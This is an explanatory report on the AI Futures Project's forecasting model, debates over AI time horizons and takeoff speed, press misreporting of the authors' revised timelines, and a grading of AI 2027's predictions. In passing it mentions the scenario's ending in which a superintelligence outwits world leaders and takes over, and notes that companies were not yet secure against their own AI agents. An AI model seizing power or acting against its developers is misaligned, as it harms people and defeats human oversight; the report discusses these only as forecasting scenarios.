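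Kokotajlo answered with a toy model that compares how people and AI benefit from extra time. AI starts ahead because it can produce a decent answer almost at once, but people gain more from each additional hour. If AI starts 10 points ahead and people gain 1 more point an hour than AI, people catch up after ten hours, which is the AI's horizon. As AI gets better at using extra time, people take longer to catch up. Once AI gains as much from each hour as people do, they never catch up, and its horizon is infinite.

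In this toy model, ordinary improvement is enough to produce an infinite horizon, but only if it closes the gap in hourly gains completely. If the gap halved every few months but never disappeared, the horizon would keep doubling at a constant rate, as in a plain exponential. The physicist also pointed out that extra computing time eventually stops improving AI's results, and thought the same would be true of people. Kokotajlo agreed that both curves flatten, but said that versions of the toy model with flattening curves led to the same qualitative conclusion. He also called a plain exponential with a lower required horizon a reasonable alternative, and the model lets users choose it.

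Another reader accepted the argument for superexponential growth but questioned its use. The argument describes how METR's measure responds as AI becomes more capable, whereas the date of the AC depends on how soon AI can do all the coding. If horizons shoot up for reasons built into the measure, a given horizon might indicate less practical ability than it would on a plain exponential, so the threshold for an AC should be higher. One of the authors replied that a very long horizon is direct evidence that an AI can do all the coding. That is fair for a measured horizon, but nobody has measured horizons of several years, and the mapping from such horizons to real work is a guess.

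Kokotajlo leaned against interpreting the faster growth in horizons since 2024 as the beginning of the superexponential trend. Progress on other benchmarks had also sped up, including some that nobody expects to follow a superexponential trend. AI companies had begun to expand reinforcement learning rapidly in 2024, and they can't keep doing so at the same pace once it takes up most of their training compute. He therefore thought growth would more likely than not slow within a year or two. He still considered it possible, though unlikely, that horizons were already starting to grow towards infinity.

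### Which numbers rest on data

AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its parameter values come from data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". METR's measurements support the current horizon and, less firmly, its doubling time. For another parameter, Lifland used data from Epoch AI, a research organisation, on how quickly a given level of AI ability becomes cheaper. To estimate how quickly AI's research taste would improve, the authors looked at how quickly AI had moved from weak to strong human performance on various other measures. This evidence is indirect, because an AI can advance quickly on a test of knowledge and still be slow to learn which experiments are worth running.

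The required horizon and how much easier each doubling becomes are both matters of judgement. On the required horizon, a reader noted that METR usually tests AI with simple general-purpose tools, so an AI with better tools might replace coders at a shorter measured horizon. Lifland agreed that this could justify a lower requirement, but he hadn't allowed for it because he didn't expect a large effect.

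The estimate of how much AI already speeds up research also relies on judgement. In December, Lifland's central estimate was that AI made software research at AI companies 1.1 times as fast, the same figure the April model had assumed for that spring. The direct evidence conflicted. In a survey at the AI company Anthropic, some researchers claimed that AI had more than doubled their productivity, but METR's 2025 trial had found that developers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

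The length of takeoff depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves. The METR researcher thought that experiments on this were needed and now possible. He also doubted that the scale for human taste could be extended far beyond the best people. Taken literally, the scale implies that a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would get about 50 times as much value from each experiment. One of the authors replied that the model limits how high taste can go, and that a survey of 12 people roughly supported the scale within the human range. He added that the results of such a small survey should be treated with great caution.

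### The forecasts and the authors' adjustments

Each author entered his own parameter values, ran many simulations, and then adjusted the results for what he thought the model had missed.

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| AC, median from the model | Late 2029 | Late 2030 |
| AC, all-things-considered median | Late 2029 | First half of 2032 |
| TED-AI, all-things-considered median | December 2030 | January 2035 |
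| Time from AC to ASI, all-things-considered median | 1.5 years | 2 years |

Lifland set his date for the AC about a year and a half later than the model's, mainly because the model might contain mistakes he hadn't found. He had done the same in April, and he now thought that his own date for the superhuman coder (SC) looked more accurate than the April model's. He said the new model needed less correction because the team had tested it much more thoroughly. The two adjustments are nearly the same number of years, but the December one is a smaller share of the time remaining, and part of it allows for shortages of training data. He remained very uncertain, and in the announcement he gave a 10% chance that the AC would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after 2085.

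Lifland moved TED-AI in the opposite direction. In January, AI Futures Project said his median of January 2035 was about a year and a half earlier than the model's, which puts the model's around mid-2036. The model's medians for the AC and TED-AI were therefore more than five years apart, while his were less than three years apart. He thought the model's takeoff was too slow because it left out automated hardware research and wider economic automation. He raised the probability of superintelligence (ASI) within three years after the AC from 43% to 60%, but the probability of ASI within one year only from 26% to 30%.

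Kokotajlo kept the model's median for the AC and widened the range on both sides. He gave about a 9% chance that things would go "crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of still having no AGI in 2050. His intuition was that the AC could not be more than five years away, since AI had improved so much in the previous five. This conflicted with the model, and he decided that his intuition was probably wrong. He still expected much the same sequence of events as in AI 2027, but a year or two slower and with no company as far ahead as the fictional OpenBrain.

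He also gave reasons for both earlier and later dates. Like Lifland, he counted caution about mistakes as a reason for later dates. He doubted that online learning, in which an AI keeps learning while it works, or the ability to learn from little data had reached human level. But he thought AI might automate most AI research without either, and that automated researchers could then help solve the remaining problems. He also had private information that favoured somewhat earlier dates. He wanted better measurements of coding uplift and gave some weight to the growth of AI companies' revenue, both of which became more important in his later revisions. He planned to revisit his forecast within one to three months.

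His TED-AI median of December 2030 was less than six months later than the "around 2030" he had given in November. Lifland's median of January 2035 was about the same as his November forecast. Both had already included most of the new model's effect in their personal forecasts before its release.

The model's website opened with a single run using Lifland's median parameters, which put the AC in 2031 and superintelligence in 2034. Several newspapers mistook these dates for Kokotajlo's predictions. The dates did not match Lifland's own forecast either. The run reached superintelligence about two years before the median date his full set of simulations gave for TED-AI, an easier milestone. Long delays in some of the simulations account for the gap.

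### Why the model moved by three to five years

The authors compared the old and new models using Lifland's parameters and the superhuman coder (SC), the milestone that the April model had forecast. With median parameters, the time-horizon version of the April model gave January 2027 if growth was superexponential and September 2028 if it was exponential. The new model gave December 2031, about five years later than the first date and three and a quarter years later than the second. The authors focused on the five-year difference because the new model also uses superexponential growth, and they divided it roughly as follows.

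| Change in the model | Years later |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for how time horizons grow | 1 |
| Less help from AI before the SC | 2 |
| Slower projected growth in the leading company's compute and staff | 1 |
| Limited compute for experiments | 1 |

AI helps less before the SC for two reasons. The first is diminishing returns, which the April model had left out without its authors noticing. In that model, AI that permanently doubled the pace of software research would also permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency. In the new model, the growth rate doubles at first and then falls back as ideas get harder to find. With β at 0.315 and no further help from AI, the company's software ends up about nine times as efficient as it would otherwise have been, but its efficiency grows no faster than before. This gain is large, but much smaller than a permanently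 doubled growth rate would eventually give.

The second reason is that partly capable AI speeds up research less in the new model. The authors attribute about half of this difference to the bug that titotal had exposed in the April program. The other half comes from their choice of method, since even without the bug, the April rule gave a larger speedup than the new model for AI that can do some of the coding. In the new model, even when AI writes much of the code, researchers may still have to wait for people to finish the rest, and then for chips to run the experiments on.

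The five-year figure is a poor measure of how much the authors learned in December, because it compares the new model with the April model as they first published it, errors included. Their corrections had already moved the April model's median for the SC more than two years later, so the new model added nearly three years.

New evidence about AI progress explains only a small part of the shift. The authors attribute 0.6 of the five years to 80% time horizons that grew more slowly than their earlier parameters had predicted. Their comparison used only the 80% measure, so it left out the strong result of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the 50% horizon. The expected slowdown in compute and hiring is a forecast, not an observation. The other changes correct or extend the earlier model, and the authors could have made most of them in April 2025 if they had thought of them.

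### Why takeoff became slower

In April the authors estimated how long AI would take to get from one milestone to the next, then shortened those times to allow for faster research. They assumed the company's compute stayed constant. The speed of takeoff therefore depended almost entirely on whether each doubling of AI's contribution to research took less time than the one before. With their median values, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one. At that ratio, an endless series of doublings would take only about 3.3 times as long as the first one alone.

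The new model applies the same test to research taste alone. AI's taste doubles each time software becomes about 16 times as efficient, and by then further improvements are 2.4 times as hard to find. Doubled taste only partly makes up for this, so with Lifland's median parameters the next doubling takes 2.4 / 2, or about 1.2, times as long. If each doubling took 0.7 times as long as the one before, ten doublings would take 3.2 times as long as the first, compared with 26 times as long at a ratio of 1.2. The authors attribute most of the change to their estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves, which they had now tried to base on historical data.

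During takeoff, the leading company keeps adding chips and better coding still helps a little, so progress can be fast even if the taste feedback loop slows down. The new model therefore gives fewer very slow takeoffs than the April model, in which weak feedback could leave AI short of superintelligence for a very long time. It also gives fewer very fast ones.

The uncertainty is also large. In 38% of Lifland's simulations, improvements in research taste alone make each doubling faster than the last, and in 17% they do so at least as strongly as in the April model. Separately, the new model gives a 38% chance that AI will get from superhuman coder to superintelligence at least as quickly as the April model's median. The authors no longer treated such a fast takeoff as the central case, but they still thought it quite likely.

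Early dates and fast takeoffs tend to occur together in the simulations. Of the simulations that reach the SC in 2027, 35% have stronger feedback from taste than the April model's median, compared with 17% of all simulations. The same parameters can make automation more useful both before and after the SC. The authors also assumed that AI that improves quickly at coding tends to improve quickly in taste.

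A late start can also slow takeoff. One author changed the model in two ways, each of which delayed the AC until around the beginning of 2040. The first made each doubling only slightly easier than the last, and the second lengthened the current doubling time to 9.5 months. In both cases, superintelligence followed about four years and two months after the AC. The author attributed this mainly to compute growing more slowly by then. Kokotajlo was not sure the model was right about this, because companies would have accumulated vast amounts of compute by then and the first methods to succeed might use it inefficiently. AI could then make very fast progress by improving those methods.

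### What the model leaves out

The model omits the automation of hardware research, chip production and the wider economy. AI that could design better chips, build factories or increase the economy's output would give its developer more compute than the authors project. The authors conclude that the model underestimates the probability of takeoffs shorter than ten years. These activities take longer to speed up than software research, but Lifland thought even one year might be enough for them to make a substantial difference. He considered them especially important when improvements in taste alone are not enough for a fast takeoff.

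The model implicitly assumes that training data improves in proportion to algorithms. Lifland guessed that modelling data separately would make his dates a little later, particularly if AI-generated data turned out to be a poor substitute for real data. Another reader on LessWrong argued that much recent progress came from expensive data written by experts and from giving AI more computing time for each answer, and that companies couldn't keep increasing either at the same rate. Lifland said his 5.5-month doubling time already allowed for some of this, since it was slower than the recent trend.

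The model also uses fixed shares of the company's compute for training, experiments and running AI coders. A real company could change these shares once it had far more coding labour than its experiments required. It could also turn to research that needs more thought and fewer chips, which Lifland expected to speed up takeoff somewhat. Kokotajlo wanted to look further into steps that must happen in sequence, since more compute for experiments can't always shorten them.

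One LessWrong commenter thought that the model misrepresented research taste. People learn which experiments are worth running by running experiments, and that knowledge goes out of date as the field moves on. An AI that had read every textbook would have a good start but would still need new results to keep its judgement current. In the model, taste improves with effective compute, whether or not the company has run the experiments that could teach it. If the commenter is right, a shortage of chips slows research by limiting both the number of experiments and how well AI learns to choose them.

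Adding all these effects would further complicate an already complicated model. METR's simpler alternative has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and predicts 99% automation of AI research and development around 2032. The similar date mildly supports the authors' forecast, since it doesn't depend on every detail of their simulation. But METR's researcher had studied their model closely before building his own, and both models needed an estimate of how quickly AI takes over research work, for which there was still little direct data.

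## How the later dates were reported and criticised, November 2025 to January 2026

When Kokotajlo wrote on X in November 2025 that events were running somewhat slower than his scenario, critics took it as an admission that AI 2027 had failed. After the new model came out on 31 December, newspapers in several countries reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his predicted date for the end of the world. He and his co-authors replied on 27 January 2026 that much of the coverage was wrong. They were mostly right, though they had contributed to some of the errors.

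### The reaction to Kokotajlo's post

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University, had called the scenario a work of fiction when it came out. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he told readers they could rest more easily and argued that the United States had built its AI policy, and was rebuilding its economy, around a fantasy. According to Marcus, Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, was angry that the authors had sold him "a bill of goods".

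People understandably felt misled. AI 2027 had a year in its title, but its authors' median forecasts were already later than 2027 when they published it, and seven months afterwards they were later still. Most people who had read the scenario, or had only heard of it, would never see a post on X about the change.

Kokotajlo defended himself in the post itself, writing, "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published". In the January correction, he, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead explained that the title fits with this because 2027 was Kokotajlo's modal year, not his median. The authors hadn't hidden this. Alexander's launch post in Astral Codex Ten was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

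That answers the charge of concealment, but it doesn't make 2027 a good title. Readers of a dated scenario will assume that the authors expect the events by about that date, but a modal year can have a probability well below one half. Lifland was still imprecise about the distinction in August 2026, when he told AXRP that the scenario's timing reflected what the team thought most likely, and that "we could debate" whether this meant the median or the mode.

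Marcus read too much into the new date. He wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. A median of around 2030 means roughly even odds by then, so "probably" is barely justified, and only if the decade ends in 2029. Marcus also stated that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Kokotajlo's post didn't support this, because a median of around 2030 leaves substantial probability for earlier years. A year later, after the authors' dates had moved earlier again, the blogger Zvi wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that he thought the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was not far under 50%.

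Marcus made a better argument in his original review, where he called the scenario conceivable but thought it vastly more likely that the future would go differently. Lifland agrees that any specific detail is unlikely. He told AXRP that he gave perhaps a 10 or 20% chance to the story's outcome in which AIs come to value, for their own sake, things that are useful for almost any goal. He and Marcus mainly disagreed about whether the probability of AGI by the end of 2027 was about 40%, as Kokotajlo thought, or close to zero. Moving the median from 2028 to 2030 doesn't settle that question.

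### What the newspapers reported in January

The Guardian opened its article by reporting that a leading expert had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The Irish Examiner also ran the article, under the title *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. According to the Guardian, Kokotajlo's team had named 2027 as the year of "fully autonomous coding" but now expected it in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. The reporter added that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines.

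The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* gave the same 2034 date and reported a delay of "about three years" to the whole process. The headline's warning came from Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at the University of Oxford, who was talking about what could happen if nobody works out how to make AI safe. The newspaper tied his warning to a "doom timeline", although Barez had told its reporter that he didn't agree with the scenario's timeline.

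Inc, an American business magazine, got the original forecast wrong as well. Its article, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), begins by claiming that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027. In the scenario, that happens in 2030, and only in one of the two endings. The scenario came out in April 2025, so the writer may have combined two dates. Inc then reported that Kokotajlo now expected superintelligence in 2034 and didn't know if or when AI would destroy humanity, implying that he had previously claimed to know. Ekko Noticias published a Spanish version, *Un experto en IA predijo que la IA acabaría con la humanidad*, in which the writer concludes that the arrival of superintelligence is much less clear than AI 2027 had suggested.

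AI Futures Project also objected to articles in the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post. The Mirror's headline was "AI expert reveals exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity", although the forecasters stress their uncertainty. The Post's headline was "The world has a few more years".

Other outlets quickly repeated the story and added their own errors. On 6 January the Hungarian site Qubit ran *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026), or "AI isn't developing fast enough, the end of the world has to be postponed". Its writer said AI would be able to develop itself in the early 2030s "at the earliest", which turned a central estimate into a minimum. In about half of Kokotajlo's simulations, AI had fully automated coding before the end of 2029. In *AI apokalipsa se odgađa*, the Croatian site tportal kept the Guardian's caveat that 2027 had only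 been the most likely year, but wrote in the headline that Kokotajlo had warned of the end of the world by 2027.

Several of these outlets remarked that the new forecast had no date for the destruction of humanity. The December model forecasts only what AI will be able to do and when, and the April timelines and takeoff forecasts had no extinction date either, so the missing date doesn't signal a retreat. The deaths in 2030 come from one ending of the AI 2027 story. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of AI Futures Project's correction asked how the authors' estimate of the chance of catastrophe had changed. One author replied that he didn't track it closely, and that over the past few years bad news about governance and good news about technical safety had roughly cancelled out.

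Two newspapers also gave a misleading reason for the new dates. The Independent presented Kokotajlo's remark that things were going "somewhat slower" as his explanation of the December revision, and the Guardian put it directly after the new dates. Kokotajlo had written the remark in November, before the model came out, about his own forecast. Readers of either article would have concluded that AI had fallen years behind expectations, when the authors had mainly changed how they calculated the date. The correction doesn't mention this mistake, which may have misled readers more than the confusion over modes and medians.

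### What the outside experts said

Malcolm Murray, who specialises in managing AI risks and helped write the International AI Safety Report, told the Guardian that many other people had moved their timelines later over the past year. He thought they had realised "how jagged AI performance is", meaning that AI does very well at some tasks and badly at others. Greenblatt and Jurkovic were among those who had moved their timelines later, though Greenblatt gave a different main reason.

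Murray also said that a scenario like AI 2027 would require AI with many more practical skills, and that inertia in the real world would delay complete societal change. His point about skills resembles the benchmarks-and-gaps argument, which the authors had used in April. Inertia is a weaker objection to their dates for automated coding and research than to the later part of the story, in which a superintelligence outwits world leaders and takes over. Coding and research happen inside an AI company, which can adopt its own tools without waiting for the rest of society. Andrea Castagna, an AI policy researcher in Brussels, made a similar point about the military. She told the Guardian that having a superintelligent computer doesn't mean that anyone can integrate it into strategic documents compiled over 20 years.

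Henry Papadatos, who runs the French nonprofit SaferAI, questioned the term AGI. He said it made sense when AI systems could only do narrow things such as play chess or Go, but it means less now that they are already quite general. This is a fair criticism of a headline about when AGI will arrive, but it applies less to the authors' narrower milestones. Qubit reported Papadatos as saying that today's systems are versatile and yet haven't tried to take over the world, which is not what the Guardian had quoted.

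None of these comments addressed the December model or why its dates differed from April's. They are general reasons to doubt early AGI and would have applied equally if the authors had not changed their forecast.

### Whether the authors had been confident about 2027

In its correction, AI Futures Project sorted the errors into three groups and named the outlets responsible for each. It accused the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror of implying that the authors had once been confident a milestone such as AGI would arrive in 2027.

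Neither Kokotajlo nor Lifland had been confident that AGI would arrive by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo had put the chance at 40%, and Lifland's median was 2031. *AI 2027* had warned that "much of this is guesswork", and its website calls the undertaking "an impossible task". Inc's opening sentence is therefore indefensible. The complaint against the Guardian is weaker, because its reporter included the "most likely" caveat in the same sentence as the year.

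The caveat may not have helped much, however. Many people take "most likely" to mean "probable", but a year with a probability of 20% is the most likely one if every other year has less. A commenter on the correction suggested using standard verbal labels for degrees of probability, so that readers would know what each phrase meant. Giving the 40% figure would have been even simpler, and it would have made a striking story without suggesting that anyone was sure.

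### Comparing like with like

The authors also complained that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared an old modal year with the result of a single run of the new model on median inputs. The Post had also compared the old mode with the new medians that Kokotajlo gave on X. The table separates these measures. Its model figures use Lifland's parameters. The April model figures come from the time-horizon version as first published, and the single run for April uses superexponential growth.

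| Forecast | April 2025 | December 2025 to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's modal year for AGI | 2027 | Not prominently reported |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 |
| Model's modal year for automated coding | 2026 (SC) | Not prominently reported |
| Model's median for automated coding | August 2027 (SC) | Late 2030 (AC, somewhat easier) |
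| Model's single run with median inputs | January 2027 (SC) | December 2031 (SC) |

If a year given without a month means the middle of that year, Kokotajlo's median for AGI shifted later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. Comparing Kokotajlo's old mode with his new median mistakenly makes his shift look a year longer, at three and a half years. His new mode was probably earlier than his new median, as was the case in April.

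For automated coding, the mistake didn't exaggerate the change in the model. The newspapers' comparison of 2027 with the early 2030s suggests a delay of about four years, while the proper comparison between single runs, from January 2027 to December 2031, gives nearly five. The Independent's "about three years" is close to the change in the medians and to the authors' figure for the exponential version of the April model. The press was therefore right that the forecasts had moved several years later, but had no sound basis for the particular numbers it compared.

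The authors called the comparison wrong "but tricky" and accepted part of the blame, because they hadn't reported their new mode or their old medians very prominently. In early January, a reporter comparing medians would have had to look for the April figures in old supplements and posts. The authors added that, judging by the feedback they had received, people other than journalists had also had trouble following the changes.

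### Whose forecast the 2034 date was

The remaining complaint was that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had presented the default run on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, although it used Lifland's parameters.

This confusion probably distorted Kokotajlo's forecast more than comparing modes with medians did. His median for the Automated Coder (AC) was late 2029, and his median for the time from AC to superintelligence was a year and a half. Together they suggest superintelligence around mid-2031, about three years earlier than 2034, though this is a rough figure because medians don't add up exactly.

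The page had a note at the top left saying that the default dates used Lifland's parameters, so a careful reporter could have avoided the mistake. The authors' list of outlets that made it is questionable. It includes The Independent, which attributed 2034 to the group's modelling and separately gave Kokotajlo's own prediction as "around 2030". The authors left out Inc, which had stated that Kokotajlo forecast superintelligence for 2034.

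### What the authors changed

After the articles appeared, the authors made Kokotajlo's parameters the default on the model's website. They also added a paragraph to the foreword of AI 2027 saying that they had never been confident AGI would arrive in 2027. The correction included fuller tables of their old and new forecasts and a graph of both men's medians going back to 2018. These changes make January's mistakes harder to repeat, although people who know the scenario only from its title or from news reports won't see them.

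The authors wrote to the general contact address of each publication. Only one replied, and it denied that anything in its article was wrong. A commenter on LessWrong advised them to approach the reporters and their editors directly.

Another commenter criticised the correction for concentrating on dates. He would have been more interested in which facts or ways of framing the problem the authors now saw differently. One of the authors accepted the point and referred him to the reasoning in the December announcement. The authors had concentrated on dates because the newspapers had. In a footnote, they wrote that the speed of takeoff is at least as important to forecast as the dates and gets far less attention. The December model forecast a slower takeoff than before in the typical case, which neither the Guardian nor the Independent reported.

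## Grading the scenario's predictions against events, February to August 2026

On 12 February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which compared the scenario's predictions about 2025 with what had happened. They concluded that progress on the numerical predictions was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's speed and that most of the other predictions were on pace. They raised the figure to about 75% in July and to between 70 and 90% in August. These percentages depend a good deal on which predictions they counted and how they averaged them.

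### How a prediction becomes a pace

For each numerical prediction, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated a "pace of progress" multiplier. This is the time the scenario took to reach a given level divided by the time it actually took, both measured from April 2025, when AI 2027 came out. A pace of 1 means that events are moving as fast as the scenario predicted, and a pace of 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast.

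OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the scenario, leading AI companies are worth $500 billion by June, but OpenAI reached that figure only in October. Counting from the start of April, the scenario's increase takes two and a half months, to the middle of June, while the actual increase took six, to the start of October. The actual pace was therefore about 42% of the predicted one, close to the 44% that Lifland later quoted for valuation.

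When the actual result is still below the predicted level, the pace of progress is calculated from when the scenario passed the actual result. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. On a straight line from 72% to 85%, the scenario passes 74.5% about a fifth of the way along, so progress was roughly 0.2 times the predicted pace.

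### Fifteen predictions, several averages

The February review covered 15 numerical predictions, seven of them about computing power. If every prediction counts equally, the mean pace is 75% and the median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average within each category first and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66%. They argued that compute shouldn't make up almost half of the grade, because they were much more unsure about how capable an AI companies can build with their compute than about how much compute companies will have.

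That reason is sensible, and the choice wasn't self-flattering, because it made their own scenario look slower. But it does change the dates. If the whole scenario runs at 84% of its original speed, the automation of coding moves from the start of 2027 to about May 2027. At 58%, it moves to about April 2028.

### Results by category

The table's paces for time horizon, valuation and research speed-up are the authors' own. The SWE-bench pace comes from the straight-line calculation above, and the revenue pace follows from Lifland's remark that revenue and valuation together averaged 80%.

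| Measure | AI 2027 | Reality | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | About 0.2 |
| 80% time horizon | On course for a superhuman coder in March 2027 | Slightly ahead of that course | 1.04 |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | About 1.16 |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.44 |
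| AI's speed-up of software research | Rising from the authors' April 2025 estimate | Still near that estimate at the end of 2025 | 0.17 |
| Compute | Rapid growth | Mostly as predicted | Mostly near 1 |

Other forecasters made similar mistakes about benchmarks and revenue. In the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, respondents expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They also expected AI companies' combined revenue to be about half the actual total, whereas AI 2027's revenue forecast was much closer.

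The time horizon figure depends on which version of the scenario's curve one uses. The authors got 1.04 by taking a typical run of their April model among those that reach a superhuman coder (SC) in March 2027, and adjusting for METR's newer set of tasks. The pace was only 0.66 against the faulty curve on the AI 2027 website. They wrote that if they had used their December model in April 2025, the figure would have fallen between the two.

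The choice of curve will matter even more for later gradings. In its outlook for 2026, AI Futures Project gave two targets for the end of the year. The April model, run at the scenario's speed, reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks. The December model, adjusted to the same speed, reaches about a year, which is around 17 times as long. A horizon of two months would therefore be well ahead of the first target but far behind the second.

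The largest single training run was the possible exception for compute. In AI 2027, OpenBrain trains its public model Agent-0 with 10^27 arithmetic operations, 50 times as many as GPT-4 needed. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no company had yet done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, which OpenAI released in February 2025. They couldn't rule out a larger one because companies disclose so little about training.

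### The predictions without numbers

The scenario's description of mid-2025 held up well. It predicted that companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants that could order a burrito, but that few people would use them. In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with an animation of it booking a trip, but struggled to attract users. The scenario also predicted that coding agents would work more like employees, and by September, Anthropic's coding agent had annualized revenue of over $500 million. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought that coding agents might have been slightly more reliable than they had expected, and that people gave them instructions through workplace chat less often than expected.

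AI 2027's clearest miss for late 2025 was how close the race between American companies would be. In the scenario, OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, but the authors estimated that the real lead was no more than two. A reader added that companies now release their best models soon after building them, while OpenBrain keeps its best model to itself for months. One of the authors agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it.

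Other grades were more generous. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that AI's ability to help make biological weapons was on track, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both moved to stricter safeguards against it. A reader objected that the companies had acted as a precaution. Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for its stricter level, and the studies mostly tested help for novices. Another reader noticed that the authors' April graph shows Agent-1, OpenBrain's next model, with an 80% time horizon of between a week and a month. No public model was near that at the end of 2025, yet the authors had graded several statements about Agent-1 as mostly correct.

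Some of the scenario's statements provide little evidence for or against its accuracy. The authors admitted that their account of how companies train a model to follow a written specification was already true when they published it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can yet grade a claim that a model is "aligned" as they would a benchmark score.

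By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead could also judge the scenario's chapters on early and mid-2026. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) called the early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", very accurate and the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", "more of a miss". In the China chapter, the Chinese Communist Party merges the country's AI projects and makes acquiring compute a priority. The authors said they weren't experts on China but would probably have heard if this had happened.

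AI 2027 did better on China's position in the race. It has the best Chinese models about six months behind OpenBrain's. The blog version of the August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, puts the real gap at about seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A LessWrong copy gives four months instead, and argues that this may be too small because China seemed to have nothing comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The update still considers the scenario's figure of 12% for China's share of the world's AI compute reasonable. It judges real companies to be behind OpenBrain on security, since OpenBrain can protect itself against criminal hackers and disloyal employees by this point in the scenario. According to the update, Anthropic and OpenAI weren't yet secure against their own AI agents, though they may have protected the models themselves better than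 the rest of their systems.

### From a pace to a date

To turn a pace into a date, the authors stretch the scenario's calendar from its starting point in April 2025:

new date = 2025.25 + (scenario date − 2025.25) / pace

In AI 2027, takeoff lasts from the start to the end of 2027. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, the 1.75 years before takeoff would become 2.7, so takeoff would begin in December 2027. The 2.75 years before superintelligence would become 4.2, so takeoff would end around June 2029, lasting a year and a half instead of a year.

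This calculation assumes that the real world will keep moving at the same fraction of the scenario's speed. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it to fall further behind, because the AI Futures Model assumes that growth in compute and staff will slow. To account for this, they first adjusted the model so that takeoff would fall on the stretched dates if compute and staff kept growing at the same rate. They then put the expected slowdown back in, which moved takeoff to the two years from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Mid-2028 was earlier than either man's median for the full automation of coding, but a two-year takeoff was slower than Kokotajlo's median of about one year.

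The result also depends on which scenario date is used. In the August update, the authors took the start of 2027 as the scenario's date for the Automated Coder (AC) and calculated that a pace of 75% would delay it to mid-2027. The scenario's superhuman coder (SC), a slightly more demanding milestone, arrives in March 2027. At the same pace, it would arrive in November 2027.

### Did benchmarks and data centres carry the average?

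A writer at the blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mainly from things like benchmark scores and data centre construction, which don't directly measure what AI can do in the real world. He thought the most important part of the forecast was how much AI speeds up its own development, which the authors estimated was at only 17% of what they had predicted.

The complaint about data centres applies more to the averages of 75 and 84% than to the 65% average, for which the authors grouped predictions by category to keep compute from dominating. Benchmarks didn't consistently raise the average, since the time horizon was on pace but SWE-bench was one of the worst results. Research speed-up also had a large effect on the total. In an average of five equally weighted categories, raising one from 17% to 100% would add about 17 percentage points.

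Kokotajlo and Lifland both replied that the objection misread the 17%, which is a pace and not a level. They had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in April 2025, largely because of METR's downlift trial. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore about the same as their old estimate for April. In the grading, however, they measured progress from the old starting point. (Lifland's reply gives the pace as 17% slower than predicted, but this must be a slip, because he also explains why the number is "so low".)

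For example, suppose the scenario predicts that AI's speed-up of research will rise from 10% to 20% over some period, but it actually rises from 1% to 11%. Both increases are ten percentage points. Measured from the scenario's starting point of 10%, though, the actual speed-up has risen only one of the predicted ten points, which gives a pace of 0.1.

The two readings give very different dates for the AC. If AI's contribution to research grew at 17% of the predicted rate, the date formula would put the AC in mid-2035. If it grew at the predicted rate from a lower starting point, reality would be about nine months behind the scenario, and the AC would arrive in autumn 2027. The delay would probably be somewhat longer than nine months, because AI that contributes less to research also speeds up its own improvement less.

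The reply depends on the authors' estimates of a quantity that nobody can observe directly. Lifland called the figure "more of an educated guess", and a reader of the February review noted that the reported speed-ups for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%. So the objection is right that the grading provides little evidence about AI's effect on research, though the 17% doesn't show that progress there is slow.

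Kokotajlo also cited revenue in reply, which he considers pretty directly related to real-world capability. The blogger had written that revenue was at 80% of the prediction, but Lifland explained that this figure was the average of revenue and valuation. A few months after the February grading, revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario, and Lifland thought valuations were about on trend. In AI 2027, the leading company is worth $1 trillion in April 2026. A reader disputed Lifland's view of valuations because OpenAI's official valuation was $852 billion, but Lifland gave weight to prices in private share trading.

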